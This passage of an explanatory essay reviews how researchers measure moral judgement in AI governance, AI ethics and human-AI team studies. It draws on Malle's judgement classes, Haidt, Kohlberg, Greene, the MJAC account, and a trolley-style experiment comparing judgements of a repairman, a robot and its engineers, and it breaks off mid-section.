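# Measuring Moral Judgement in Studies of AI Governance, AI Ethics and Human-AI Teams

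## What moral judgement is and how a study turns it into a measure

Moral judgement is a person's assessment of an act, an agent, a rule or an outcome as right, wrong, permitted, required or blameworthy. Psychologists usually measure it by describing some conduct to people and asking them to rate it. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) now use similar methods to find out what rules the public wants for AI systems, assess whether a system behaves ethically, and learn whom people hold responsible when a person and a machine decide something together. Nobody can observe a moral judgement directly, so every such study depends on which questions it asks and on assumptions about how people reach their answers.

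*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank where a loan officer works with an AI model. An internal audit finds that the pair have been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The officer insists she followed the workflow. The vendor argues the model only recommended outcomes, and the compliance unit cannot trace the harm to any one decisive action.

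Researchers could study this case in at least three ways. In a governance study, they would ask the public what rules banks should follow when using such a system, such as whether a person must review every refusal. In an AI ethics study, they would score each of the system's decisions against an answer that someone has already marked as correct. In a study of human-AI teams, in which a person and an AI system jointly shape a decision, researchers would ask how responsible the officer and the AI each are for the refusals. All three count as research on moral judgement, though the first concerns a rule for future conduct, the second a set of past decisions, and the third responsibility for a harm.

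### From a construct to a score

A construct is something researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as blame or moral concern. An operationalisation is the question, task or score used to represent the construct. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought these terms from the social sciences into computing, where they think researchers too often treat a construct and its operationalisation as the same thing. One of their examples is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest.

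This problem arises in the lending case even before anyone asks a moral question, because "qualified" is also a construct. The auditors must have chosen some sign of it, perhaps income or repayment history, and a different sign might have given them a different list of wrongly refused applicants.

In their first experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues measured responsibility with one slider. Participants imagined themselves on the lending team and moved the slider between 0 ("I am not responsible") and 100 ("I am responsible"). In a later experiment, the sliders ran from one team member to the other, so a participant who thinks the officer and the AI are both fully responsible and one who thinks neither is responsible will both end up near the middle.

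Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when what it measures has not changed. Construct validity is how far it captures the construct it is said to capture. Jacobs and Wallach explain the difference with a simple model of measurement error:

*observed score = true value + error*

If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true value. Reliability roughly corresponds to how widely the errors scatter, and validity to whether they centre on zero. Suppose a participant gives the loan officer 80 points of blame on Monday and 20 on Friday, having learned nothing new. The scale looks unreliable, like the model that scored one New York teacher at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. But the participant may have reconsidered, in which case the scale correctly recorded a changed judgement. Researchers who rule this out rely on the stability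 assumption, that a person's moral judgements stay the same across contexts.

Averaging does not remove an error that most participants share. Men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, men by more, and a larger sample of profiles would not bring the average closer to the truth. Similarly, if people rate the loan officer harshly because they dislike banks, ten thousand ratings will still partly measure dislike of banks. Agreement among questions does not rule out a shared error either. When Nyilasy and colleagues moved from one slider to three, the three agreed well (alpha, a statistic that reaches 1 when items move together perfectly, was between .83 and .87), but three questions that share an ambiguous word could agree just as well.

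Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, which a researcher supports with several kinds of evidence. A good measure of blame for the refusals would cover everything that blame involves, agree with other sound measures of blame, and stay distinct from related constructs such as distrust of banks. Some constructs are hard to measure validly because people understand them in conflicting ways. Fairness is their main example. If two researchers give the lending system different fairness scores, they may disagree about values even though they seem to disagree about a formula.

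### Fifteen questions and four kinds of judgement

"Moral judgement" is at least as broad a term as "fairness". Malle (2020), in *Moral Judgments*, lists fifteen questions that published studies have used to measure it, citing one study for each. Some researchers asked how bad or negative a behaviour was, or whether participants disapproved of it. Others asked whether it was wrong, "morally wrong", or somewhere between "OK" and "extremely wrong". Some asked whether an act was acceptable, permissible or appropriate, whether someone should do it, or whether a choice was obligatory. Still others asked how blameworthy the behaviour was, how blameworthy the agent was, how much blame the agent deserved, or how immoral the agent was. Malle argues that results from one of these questions do not automatically apply to another.

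He sorts the questions into four classes. The last column of the table applies each class to the lending case.

| Class | Typical object | Information people use | Social function | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anything | Behaviour and outcome | Keeping track of violations, starting a search for more information | How bad are these refusals? |
| Norm judgement | An intentional action, usually before anyone performs it | The action | Teaching, persuading, affirming norms | May a bank let an AI system refuse applicants without human review? |
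| Wrongness judgement | An intentional action already performed | The action and the agent's mental states | Declaring a violation, reminding others of the norm | Was it morally wrong of the officer to follow the recommendation? |
| Blame judgement | A person's intentional action, or unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, cause, intention, mental states, preventability | Criticising the agent, regulating future behaviour | How much blame does the officer deserve? |

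Evaluations are the quickest and least specific judgements. The brain begins to distinguish bad from good within 300 to 600 milliseconds. But people also call a broken leg or an unfunny joke bad, so a badness rating need not be a moral judgement. Norm judgements guide action and presuppose that the agent could act otherwise. They also tend to be all-or-nothing. English speakers readily say "how bad" or "worse" but are much less likely to say "more permissible".

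Wrongness judgements are specifically about intentional violations. Malle drew 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English and found only one that arguably referred to something unintentional. This matters for research on AI because harm from AI systems is often unintended. If the bank's model learned from old lending records to reject a protected group, it is unclear how a participant should interpret the question of whether this was morally wrong. Malle suspects that people asked such a question answer one about blame instead.

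Blame can handle the unintended case because people use more information to reach it. On Malle's account, they first ask whether the officer helped cause the refusals. If she did, they ask whether she meant to exclude the group. If she meant to, her reasons can raise or lower the blame. If not, the blame depends on whether she could have noticed the pattern and had a duty to look for it. People can complete the whole sequence in about 1.6 seconds, so the account does not need the deliberation assumption that people reach moral judgements mainly by conscious reasoning.

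Experiments support some of these boundaries. In a study that Malle reviews, people judged a theft by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their badness ratings varied with how close they were to the thief, but their wrongness ratings did not. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015) describes an experiment by the psychologist Fiery Cushman in which Jenny welds a piece of metal in a sculpture class. Cushman varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether the partner got burned. Jenny's desires and beliefs affected the wrongness ratings, and the burn hardly did. Her desires and beliefs also affected blame, but blame rose when the partner got burned too. Similarly, if two lending teams were equally careless but only one happened to turn away qualified people, one would expect that team to receive more blame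 but similar wrongness ratings.

Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, also conclude that people weigh mental states and outcomes differently for different judgements, including those about punishment, praise and character. Malle keeps punishment and character outside his four classes. A view that the bank should pay a fine recommends a sanction, usually based on an earlier judgement of blame, and a view that the officer is a bad person is an inference from the event.

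Some parts of the scheme are better supported than others. Malle says there is little research on the social functions, he does not say how quickly people make norm judgements, and experiments that change only the wording of the question have had mixed results. The scheme is still useful for checking a study's design, because a researcher can ask which of the four judgements a question is likely to elicit.

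### Why psychologists gave up on "responsibility"

Malle's fifteen measures do not include responsibility. The term was common in moral psychology from the 1970s to the 1990s, but he reports that researchers have since almost entirely abandoned it because it is so ambiguous. "The officer is responsible" can mean that she caused the refusals, that checking them was her job, that she can make moral decisions, or that she deserves blame. Guglielmo objects that the term has no clear moral content when it means causation and is redundant when it means blame.

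Researchers studying AI still use the term, as the sliders show. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, tried to keep it useful by dividing it into eight notions of responsibility. They ran two surveys of about 200 people each on bail decisions in which the agent, either a human or an AI program, advised the judge or made the decision. Participants rated their agreement with separate statements for each notion, including that it was the agent's task to protect the defendant's rights, that the agent had the authority to prevent further offences, and that the agent should take the blame.

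People ascribed more responsibility to humans than to AI, by at least 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, when the statement concerned a task, authority, the necessary skills or an obligation to oversee. Lima and colleagues found no clear difference between humans and AI for causing the outcome, deserving blame or owing compensation. A researcher who had asked only "how responsible is the AI?" could have reported either result, depending on what participants took "responsible" to mean. This ambiguity is easy to avoid. In the lending case, a researcher can ask whether the officer had the authority to overrule the model, whether her signature caused the refusals, and how much blame she deserves, and report the answers separately.

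### Judging an act and predicting one's own choice

The same person can give conflicting answers to "Was it wrong of the officer to follow the recommendation?" and "Would you have followed it?" Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013), in *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, compared these two kinds of question with 240 students. The students read dilemmas in which harming very few people would benefit many more, and answered yes or no to "Is it acceptable to…?" and then to "Would you…?". They favoured the harmful option in 43% of their judgements and 51% of their predicted choices, so they sometimes said they would do what they had just called unacceptable. The two questions gave the same result on control problems with no moral content. Some of the gap may come from students answering one question right after the other.

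In a survey of 102 students, reported in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, those with more psychopathic traits were more willing to say they would carry out the sacrifice, but no more likely to judge it acceptable. Pooling the two questions would have obscured this difference, which is another reason to keep them separate. Predicted choices can also differ from conduct. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict whether participants would give one mouse what they believed was a real shock to spare five others.

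### What people judge and what is right

*Morality*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, distinguishes the word's descriptive sense, what people consider good or bad, from its normative sense, what actually is good or bad. Surveys and experiments produce descriptive findings. Even if most respondents would let a bank's system refuse applicants without human review, the bank may still be wrong to do it.

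*The Specification Trap* (2025) applies to AI the philosopher David Hume's argument that purely factual premises cannot entail a conclusion about what ought to be. A researcher who derives a rule from a survey therefore needs a further premise, such as that banks should follow the rules that the people affected would accept. A critic can accept every figure in the survey and still reject this reasonable premise, so governance researchers who make recommendations should write it down.

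The gap is a bigger problem for the AI ethics study, which needs a reference label, the answer that counts as correct. According to *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), researchers have well-established datasets of people's values and judgements, but no comparable ones for what each moral theory requires. If a panel of raters labels the lending decisions, a high score means that the system agrees with the panel.

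Researchers can also test whether an AI model distinguishes the two kinds of question. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) pairs "who is likely to be selected?" with "who should be selected?" for the same situation. A model that favours equal treatment when asked the "should" question may look fair, but the same answer to the "likely" question would be wrong where banks treat applicants unequally, and asking only the "should" question would not reveal that error.

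### Consequences and rules

Two families of moral theory come up repeatedly in this research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences. A consequentialist would compare all the lending system's effects, on the people it turns away and on everyone else, with those of other ways of lending.

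According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), deontological theories hold that whether a choice is right depends on whether it conforms to a moral norm, and the most familiar ones forbid some choices however good their effects. A deontologist could hold that a bank must never refuse people because they belong to a protected group, even if refusing them allowed it to lend to more people overall.

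Researchers can build one of these views into a questionnaire without intending to. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) describes a pilot survey that asked about the desired and risky consequences of AI. The team had taken this consequentialist framing from earlier opinion research, and later noted that they could have asked "What rules should a beneficial AI technology follow?" In the lending case, a questionnaire about benefits and risks would collect estimates of harm from someone whose real objection is that the bank broke a rule.

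## Stating what a study assumes about how people judge

Researchers can also build assumptions about how people reach their judgements into a study. In *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, Ma, Chong and colleagues (2026) looked for such assumptions in empirical research on the ethics of AI published from 2010 to 2025. They conducted a problematizing review, in which reviewers question what a body of research takes for granted, and identified two dominant assumptions. The deliberation assumption is that moral judgements about AI rely primarily on rational deliberation, and the stability assumption is that these judgements stay the same across contexts.

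Ma and colleagues drew on two philosophical debates. Rationalists and non-rationalists disagree about how moral judgements develop, while absolutists and contextualists disagree about whether judgements hold across contexts. Ma and colleagues found assumptions about both questions in research on AI development and governance, on the ethical evaluation of AI, and on joint human-AI agency. They argue that these assumptions shape research questions, methods, and how researchers define and measure constructs. They also think many studies treat the question of which actions are right as settled, even though debate over it has intensified as AI systems have become more autonomous and harder to understand. They propose five research approaches for examining rational, non-rational and context-sensitive processes.

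Neither assumption is obviously mistaken. Psychologists have defended versions of both, and the alternatives have problems of their own.

### Reasoning and intuition

Much of the case for deliberation goes back to the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. In his 1971 talk *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education*, he describes a man named Heinz whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist sells the only promising drug for $2,000, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can raise only about half the price, so he breaks in and steals the drug. In a national survey, 75% of American adults called the theft wrong, though most said they might do it themselves.

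Kohlberg was more interested in people's reasons than in their verdicts. He built a sequence of six stages from the way 75 American boys reasoned about such dilemmas. Someone at stage 1 thinks an act is bad if it brings punishment, and someone at stage 2 thinks it is good if it serves their own needs. Stage 3 centres on other people's approval, and stage 4 on law and order. At stage 5 people appeal to individual rights and to rules that a society has agreed on, and at stage 6 to universal principles of justice. The stages are defined independently of what a person decides, so approving of the theft does not place anyone at a particular stage.

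Kohlberg also reported that about half of most people's thinking falls at a single stage, whatever the dilemma. This is evidence of some stability, but the other half falls at other stages, so even on his account a person will not reason the same way every time.

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt (2001) argues that reasoning usually comes after the judgement. His best-known case is a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people immediately say this was wrong and then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding, remember the contraception, and often end by saying that they just know it is wrong. Haidt calls the immediate response a moral intuition, a judgement that appears in consciousness without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. The person then reasons to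 defend that judgement.

Haidt's social intuitionist model has four main links. An intuition produces a judgement, and the person then finds reasons to support it. Those reasons may trigger new intuitions in someone else, and people also adopt their friends' judgements without hearing any reasons. Haidt added two links, which he expected to be rarer, through which private deliberation can change a judgement. A person may reason to a conclusion that overrides a weak intuition, or may imagine someone else's position and feel a competing intuition.

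The evidence includes a study in which Haidt and two colleagues told Americans and Brazilians about offensive but harmless acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants agreed that nobody was hurt, yet they usually called the acts wrong. Their answers about whether watching the act would bother them predicted their judgements better than their answers about harm did. Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because much of his evidence came from research outside morality. The use of taboo acts may also favour his view, because people have probably had more practice at giving reasons about unfair hiring than about incest.

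### Two processes, and doubts about them

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) proposed that emotion plays a larger role in judging some dilemmas than others. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of switching it. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger onto the track, and most people disapprove. Greene and colleagues proposed that the thought of pushing someone provokes a stronger emotional response than the thought of switching the trolley.

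They scanned nine people's brains in each of two experiments while the participants judged 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas, labelled "personal", involved close physical harm, like the push. These produced more activity than the others in brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion. Participants who called a personal violation appropriate took longer to answer than those who called it inappropriate, as one would expect if they had to overcome an emotional response. Response times showed no such difference for the other dilemmas. The second experiment largely replicated the brain results, but 18 participants are few for a general theory of moral judgement.

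In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, Greene, Nystrom and colleagues later reported that brain regions linked to abstract reasoning and control play a role in moral judgement. According to the resulting dual-process theory, automatic emotional responses tend to produce deontological judgements, while slower, controlled thinking tends to produce utilitarian ones, which favour the best overall consequences.

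Many critics have attacked that pairing. Kahane (2012) argues in *On the Wrong Track* that it rests on a misreading of the evidence. He cites a brain-imaging study in which neural activity differed between intuitive and counterintuitive judgements but was similar for utilitarian and deontological ones. On this view, response time does not show whether a participant followed a rule or added up consequences.

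Malle goes further and questions two premises that he thinks most critics left unchallenged: that moral judgement is a choice between deontology and utilitarianism, and that researchers can test a general theory by asking what is permissible in a dilemma. Even the evidence against Greene's theory is therefore of little use for understanding blame. Malle wants researchers to ask how automatic, how fast and how sensitive to new information each class of judgement is. He also suspects that "intuition" is too vague a term. Fast, automatic intuitions resemble simple evaluations of good and bad, but judgements of blame involve so much information about intentions and preventability that, if they count as intuitions too, intuition starts to look like the reasoning Haidt wanted it to replace.

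### Judgement as categorisation

Kohlberg, Haidt and Greene mostly tried to explain how people reach a judgement. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral judgment as categorization (MJAC)*, also try to explain why the same person's judgements vary. They assume that making a moral judgement means categorising something as right, wrong or not morally relevant, and that people do this with the same mental process they use for any other category. They also assume that people do it while pursuing some goal, so the result depends on context.

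McHugh and colleagues compare moral judgement to sorting things into the category "things to pack into a suitcase". People think of a toothbrush that way only when they are about to travel, and frequent travellers do so quickly. Similarly, a person who repeatedly treats stealing as wrong becomes faster and more consistent at judging it wrong. After enough practice, the judgement feels like applying a fixed rule, although the person still makes it afresh each time. McHugh and colleagues also give the example of a professor who, while grading papers, sees outright plagiarism as a more typical wrong than plagiarism by leaving out references. At other times, the professor may not care about students' shortcuts at all and worry more about colleagues' insecure contracts.

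McHugh and colleagues point to evidence that moral judgements vary with the order in which people read dilemmas and the language they read them in. People are more willing to endorse pushing someone off the footbridge when they read the dilemma in a second language. McHugh and colleagues think the unfamiliar language makes the usual emotional associations less prominent. They describe the similarities between moral judgement and ordinary categorisation as more suggestive than conclusive.

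MJAC predicts so much variation that it is hard to refute, particularly since no researcher can know everything a participant has learned. It does make some predictions that could fail, for example that people who excuse a friend's misconduct will gradually become more lenient about that misconduct in general. It does not directly predict some other findings, such as that people judge harm more harshly when it is a means to a goal than when it is a side effect.

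Under MJAC, deliberation and stability are separate. A well-practised judgement can be both intuitive and stable, and an unfamiliar case may require deliberation. Researchers who equate deliberation with stability or instability can make opposite predictions. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, Haidt lists intuition as context dependent and reasoning as context independent. *How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots* also uses a two-system theory, but its table of hypotheses links the fast, intuitive system to context-independent decisions and the deliberate system to context-dependent ones. Saying that a study "uses dual-process theory" therefore doesn't make clear which kind of judgement it assumes is stable across contexts.

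### From the assumption to the measure

Kohlberg's work shows how an assumption can shape a study's question, method and measure. He believed that moral judgement consists of conscious reasoning, so he asked how that reasoning develops. He therefore needed interviews in which people explained themselves at length, and he scored their explanations by the stage of reasoning they revealed. A participant who said only "it's just wrong" would have given him very little to score.

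Haidt thinks such interviews distort what they measure. A stranger who challenges every answer ("What if Heinz didn't love his wife?") forces people into effortful verbal reasoning, and the researcher may then conclude that moral judgement is mostly reasoning. Searching for reasons can also change a person's attitude for a while, so an interview may not record the view the participant arrived with.

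The same objection applies to the interviews about incest. Haidt and his colleagues expected people to hold judgements without reasons, and instructed the interviewer to undermine any reason participants gave. In Malle's summary of a later replication, 32% of those who called a scenario wrong either said it was simply wrong or admitted they had no reason. He considers this low, given the interviewer's instructions. The figure also depends on whether "because it's incest" is coded as a reason. Haidt does not count it, but other researchers do, since it names the norm that the act violated.

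McHugh and colleagues report an even larger effect of method. In three studies with 723 participants, 75% judged the incest in the story to be wrong. When the researchers offered harm as a possible reason, 67% of all participants both condemned the act and endorsed that reason. Only 21% condemned it and mentioned harm in their own words. Whether researchers conclude that people reason from harm could therefore depend on which figure they use.

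Some research on AI assumes that intuition shapes moral judgement. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* begins with dual-process theory, which attributes people's harsher judgements of utilitarian acts to automatic negative responses. This is compatible with the review, since Ma and colleagues describe the assumption that people deliberate as dominant, not universal.

It can also be hard to tell whether a study makes either assumption. Suppose researchers ask people once, on a seven-point scale, whether they accept a facial recognition system. Respondents could answer by reasoning or by intuition, and might answer differently next week. The researchers assume deliberation if they describe the average rating as the public's considered view, and stability if they apply it to places and uses they did not ask about. Reviewers therefore need to check both the measure and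 the conclusions researchers draw from it.

### A hiring algorithm under four pairs of assumptions

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people find it acceptable for an employer to use an algorithm that rejects job applicants without human review. The table shows how the study might go under each pair of assumptions.

| Assumption about judgements | Research question | Method | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
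| Deliberative and stable | Which reasons lead people to accept or reject the algorithm? | One survey with a full description and time to think | One acceptability score per person, with the reasons given |
| Deliberative and context-dependent | Which circumstances change people's reasoning? | Several versions that differ in the job, the number of applicants and the right to appeal | A score for each version, with the reasons for any difference |
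| Intuitive and stable | What lasting reaction do people have to such algorithms? | A short description and an immediate answer, with reasons requested afterwards | The first answer, averaged over several similar cases |
| Intuitive and context-dependent | Which features of a situation change the immediate reaction? | Random assignment to situations, for example as a manager or as a rejected applicant | The spread of first answers across situations, with no overall score |

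The assumptions also affect how the researcher interprets identical answers. For example, a participant might read about a supermarket with 20,000 applications for seasonal work and rate the algorithm 70 out of 100. She might then read about a hospital with 40 applicants for a nursing post and rate the same algorithm 30, explaining that nobody could read 20,000 applications.

A researcher who assumes that people deliberate and that their judgements are stable would look for one considered view behind both ratings. He might treat the gap between them as measurement error and report the average of 50, a rating she never gave. If he assumed that people deliberate but that their judgements can depend on context, the gap would be his main result, and he would treat her explanation as evidence of its cause. He could then recommend that regulators allow the algorithm only where there are too many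 applications for human review to be practical.

If he assumed that judgements are intuitive, he would trust her explanation less. He might believe she has a stable dislike of machines judging people, which the two stories happened to bring out to different degrees. He would then average her first answers over many more stories. Or he might think the stories provoked different reactions, perhaps because a hospital made her think of patients. In that case, he would change one feature at a time, for instance by giving the hospital 20,000 applicants, to find out which one mattered.

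The researcher can collect data before choosing between these views, and repeating questions or limiting the time for an answer would help him choose. But he needs to write down his assumption before he decides to average the two ratings, because readers cannot tell from the published average that the ratings differed.

### Moral advisors and the people who would use them

Papers without participants can depend on the same assumptions. The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial moral advisor, a computer program. Users would tell it their moral principles, and it would gather the relevant facts and recommend the action that best fits those principles, without the user's biases or lapses of attention. Moral experts would set some baseline limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal.

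Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, object that this proposal assumes each person has one stable set of moral values. In their view, people reconstruct their values as needed from their surroundings and the options available. How a choice is described affects what people find permissible, and an event such as seeing the video of George Floyd's murder can change their priorities quickly. Users could therefore never enter their "true" values free of context. Values also conflict. For example, a rule against racial discrimination could clash with a user's wish to favour minority-owned businesses, and the program would need a way to decide between them.

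Liu and colleagues add that a user's response to the advice is itself a moral judgement. People tend to accept information that fits their worldview and reject information that doesn't, so they may follow the program only when they already agree with it. If the program learned from these responses, it could reinforce users' existing views. Liu and colleagues see more promise in a version for hospitals, where clinicians already share a framework of four principles: autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Even there, doctors would still judge the advice with ordinary human psychology.

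Liu and colleagues also make assumptions about how people judge. They say that recent research converges on a dual-process model, in which one mental system attaches learned values directly to actions and another estimates the value of outcomes. McHugh and colleagues doubt this version of the model too, partly because it does not clearly explain why people distinguish harm as a means from harm as a side effect. But Liu and colleagues could drop the model and keep most of their objection, because it mainly requires that people's priorities vary with context, and MJAC also predicts that.

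Whether this variation is a fault is harder to settle. A recruiter who is strict with applicants in the morning and lenient in the afternoon might want an advisor precisely because her judgements vary. Liu and colleagues reply that people have to adapt to new situations, and that no objective standard makes one way of representing a situation better than another. Evidence that people vary cannot establish this last claim, which is philosophical. Haidt gives intuition a central role, but he also cites work showing that people who follow their moral intuitions can cause disastrous results in public policy. He hopes that a better understanding of intuition will help decision makers avoid such mistakes.

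### Fixed principles and changing verdicts

Researchers need to be careful when they apply the contrast between absolutist and contextualist views to data. Suppose someone holds that employers should reject applicants only for reasons relevant to the job. She accepts an algorithm that scores a typing test for a typist's post but objects to one that scores applicants' facial expressions. Her verdicts differ because she has applied the same principle to different facts.

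Kohlberg found a similar pattern when he asked boys whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. Many boys in a Taiwanese village said yes, because if she died he would have to pay for an expensive funeral. In an Atayal village, where funerals mattered less, boys at the same stage said he needed her to cook for him. Kohlberg classed both answers as stage 2 reasoning about the man's own needs. He concluded that people often make different decisions while holding the same basic values.

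A study that finds different ratings in two contexts has shown that verdicts vary, but not whether the underlying principles vary too. Asking participants what they believe about the facts is not enough to show whether those beliefs explain the difference. Haidt discusses a study by the psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues in which people who thought that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion. Turiel's team took the factual belief to explain the judgement, but Haidt replied that the judgement could equally have produced the belief.

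Varying the facts would be better. In the hiring study, the researcher could tell everyone that both algorithms predict job performance equally well. If participants believe this and still object only to the scoring of faces, a difference in perceived accuracy cannot explain their verdicts. Someone could then suggest another fixed principle, perhaps about privacy, and by adding enough principles one could fit almost any set of answers. The researcher should therefore name the principle in advance and say which verdicts would count against it.

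Consistent verdicts can also have more than one explanation. A participant may reject the algorithm at the supermarket because it is inaccurate and at the hospital because nurses deserve a conversation. On McHugh and colleagues' account, she may have no general principle, only practice at calling such systems wrong. A study of stability should specify whether it means stable verdicts, principles or ways of reasoning, since Kohlberg's evidence concerns reasoning and values, while a repeated rating measures only the verdict.

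### How people judge and whether moral truths exist

Ma and colleagues describe both of their debates as metaethical. Metaethics also includes the question of whether there are moral truths, which neither assumption answers. That question is easy to confuse with the question of how people judge, because some of the terms overlap. As Haidt explains, an intuitionist in philosophy believes that there are moral truths and that people grasp them by something like perception. Haidt's own intuitionism is a claim about what causes people's judgements. Someone could accept that claim and believe that intuitions often reveal moral truths, or that there are no moral truths.

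Kohlberg made a similar distinction in discussing Bob, a high school senior who said he would steal the drug but could not say whether it was right, since "it's all relative". According to Kohlberg, Bob had confused the fact that people hold different values with the philosophical claim that no values are justified for everyone. Greene and colleagues likewise called their conclusion about the trolley and footbridge cases "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

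If people accept a hiring algorithm at a supermarket but reject it at a hospital, this does not show that its acceptability is a matter of opinion. An ethicist who believes that all employers should follow the same rule can still expect people to apply it inconsistently, and can choose a context-sensitive measure for that reason. If she calls herself an absolutist in the paper, she should say whether the word describes her view of the rule or her assumption about how participants judge.

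## Wording the moral question and choosing who is judged

After deciding what to assume about people's judgements, a researcher still has to write the question. In the hiring study, she could ask whether an employer may let an algorithm reject applicants without human review, whether a particular rejection was wrong, or how much blame someone deserves for it. She also has to decide whether participants will judge the algorithm, a recruiter who made the same decision, or the engineers who built the algorithm. Either choice can change the result, and psychologists have studied both mostly with stories about runaway trains.

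### Permissible, wrong and blameworthy

Malle describes a 2015 experiment in which participants read a vignette (a short written case) about a sacrificial dilemma, where harming one person would save several others. A train in a mine would kill four miners unless someone switched it onto a side rail, where it would kill one. The researchers asked some participants whether switching was permissible, and 65% said yes. They told other participants what the person had decided and asked whether that decision was morally wrong. If "morally wrong" just meant "not permissible", about 35% should have called switching wrong, but 49% did. Only 15% thought it was wrong not to switch.

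The participants also explained their answers differently. Those who judged permissibility mostly mentioned good or bad consequences, while those who judged wrongness referred more often to norms and to what the person was thinking. This suggests the two groups were making different judgements. However, one group answered before the decision and the other after it, so the wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

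Other researchers have found much smaller differences. In studies that Malle reviews, O'Hara and colleagues got very similar ratings when they asked whether violations were wrong, inappropriate, forbidden or blameworthy, and Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal found no difference in average ratings among five such terms. Kneer and Machery compared cases of moral luck, in which two people do the same thing but only one causes harm. Ratings of permissibility, wrongness and blame all differed modestly between the lucky and unlucky person, and permissibility differed least.

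Malle thinks two features of these studies may have hidden real differences. First, the studies all concerned actions that someone had already performed. English speakers use "wrong" for past actions more often than "permissible", so participants may have treated a question about permissibility as one about wrongness. Second, the studies used rating scales, although people tend to treat permissibility as a yes-or-no matter.

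Malle admits that this explanation is speculative, and he recommends an experiment that varies the timing, the response format and the information separately. Without such an experiment, it is hard to know how much of the original gap came from the word "wrong". Researchers who want a norm judgement can still follow his advice and ask a yes-or-no question before participants learn what the agent did.

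Participants may also answer a different question from the one asked. In one study, people with and without psychopathy rated events from "permissible" to "forbidden". The two groups differed only on the quarter of events that involved accidents, which psychopaths rated as more permissible. But it is unclear what it means to permit an accident. Malle suspects that the comparison group treated the question as one about blame and the psychopaths did not. If so, the study did not show that psychopaths have more permissive norms.

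Survey respondents do not treat "permissible" and "not forbidden" as equivalent, although they mean the same in formal logic. A researcher therefore cannot assume that everyone who declines to forbid the hiring algorithm would allow it.

### A repairman, a robot and its engineers

Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, used the mine-train story to study the choice of target. They recruited 1,002 US adults in August 2025, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity, and gave each person one of four versions. In the first, a repairman stood at the switch, and in the second, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" did. The third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. The fourth kept the programmed robot but asked participants to judge the engineers. Everyone answered two yes-or-no questions: whether it was permissible to direct the train toward the single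 miner (or to program the robot to do so), and whether the agent should do it.

| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The four groups differed significantly on both permissibility (p = .034) and "should" (p = .006). Here p is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the versions had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when p is below .05. Answers about the repairman and about the robot without named programmers did not differ significantly on either question.

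On permissibility, the programmed robot scored 9.3 points below the repairman (p = .027) and 9.2 points below the robot without named programmers (p = .029). The engineers scored about 8 points below both the repairman and the robot without named programmers, but these differences narrowly missed significance (p = .050 and .053). On "should", the programmed robot scored 10.4 points below the robot without named programmers (p = .008), and the engineers scored 13.4 points below it (p = .001). Neither the programmed robot (p = .233) nor the engineers (p = .058) differed significantly from the repairman.

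Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter, more rule-based standards when they can see that humans designed a robot's behaviour. They argue that AI developers could therefore aim to meet the norms people apply to a human in the situation, to a machine in the situation, or to the people who program the machine.

The evidence that people judge designers by separate norms is weaker than the evidence that mentioning designers affects moral judgements. The engineers' scores never differed significantly from the repairman's and were within about 3 points of those for the robot they had programmed. Participants may have reacted to learning about the programming, whichever agent they judged. Chen and Xie also made ten pairwise comparisons between groups, and only the 13.4-point gap would remain significant after a strict correction for that number.

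Chen and Xie offer two explanations for the effect. People may find programming a robot to sacrifice someone worse than a single decision to do so, because the program turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. When participants explained their judgements in writing, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot raised this objection, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without named programmers. A language model coded these responses, and Chen and Xie treat the results as tentative. They also did not tell participants whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data, and people might judge a deliberately written rule more strictly.

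### Impermissible acts that people say someone should do

Overall, 66.8% called the act permissible and a similar share, 71.4%, said the agent should do it, but individual answers to the two questions matched less well.

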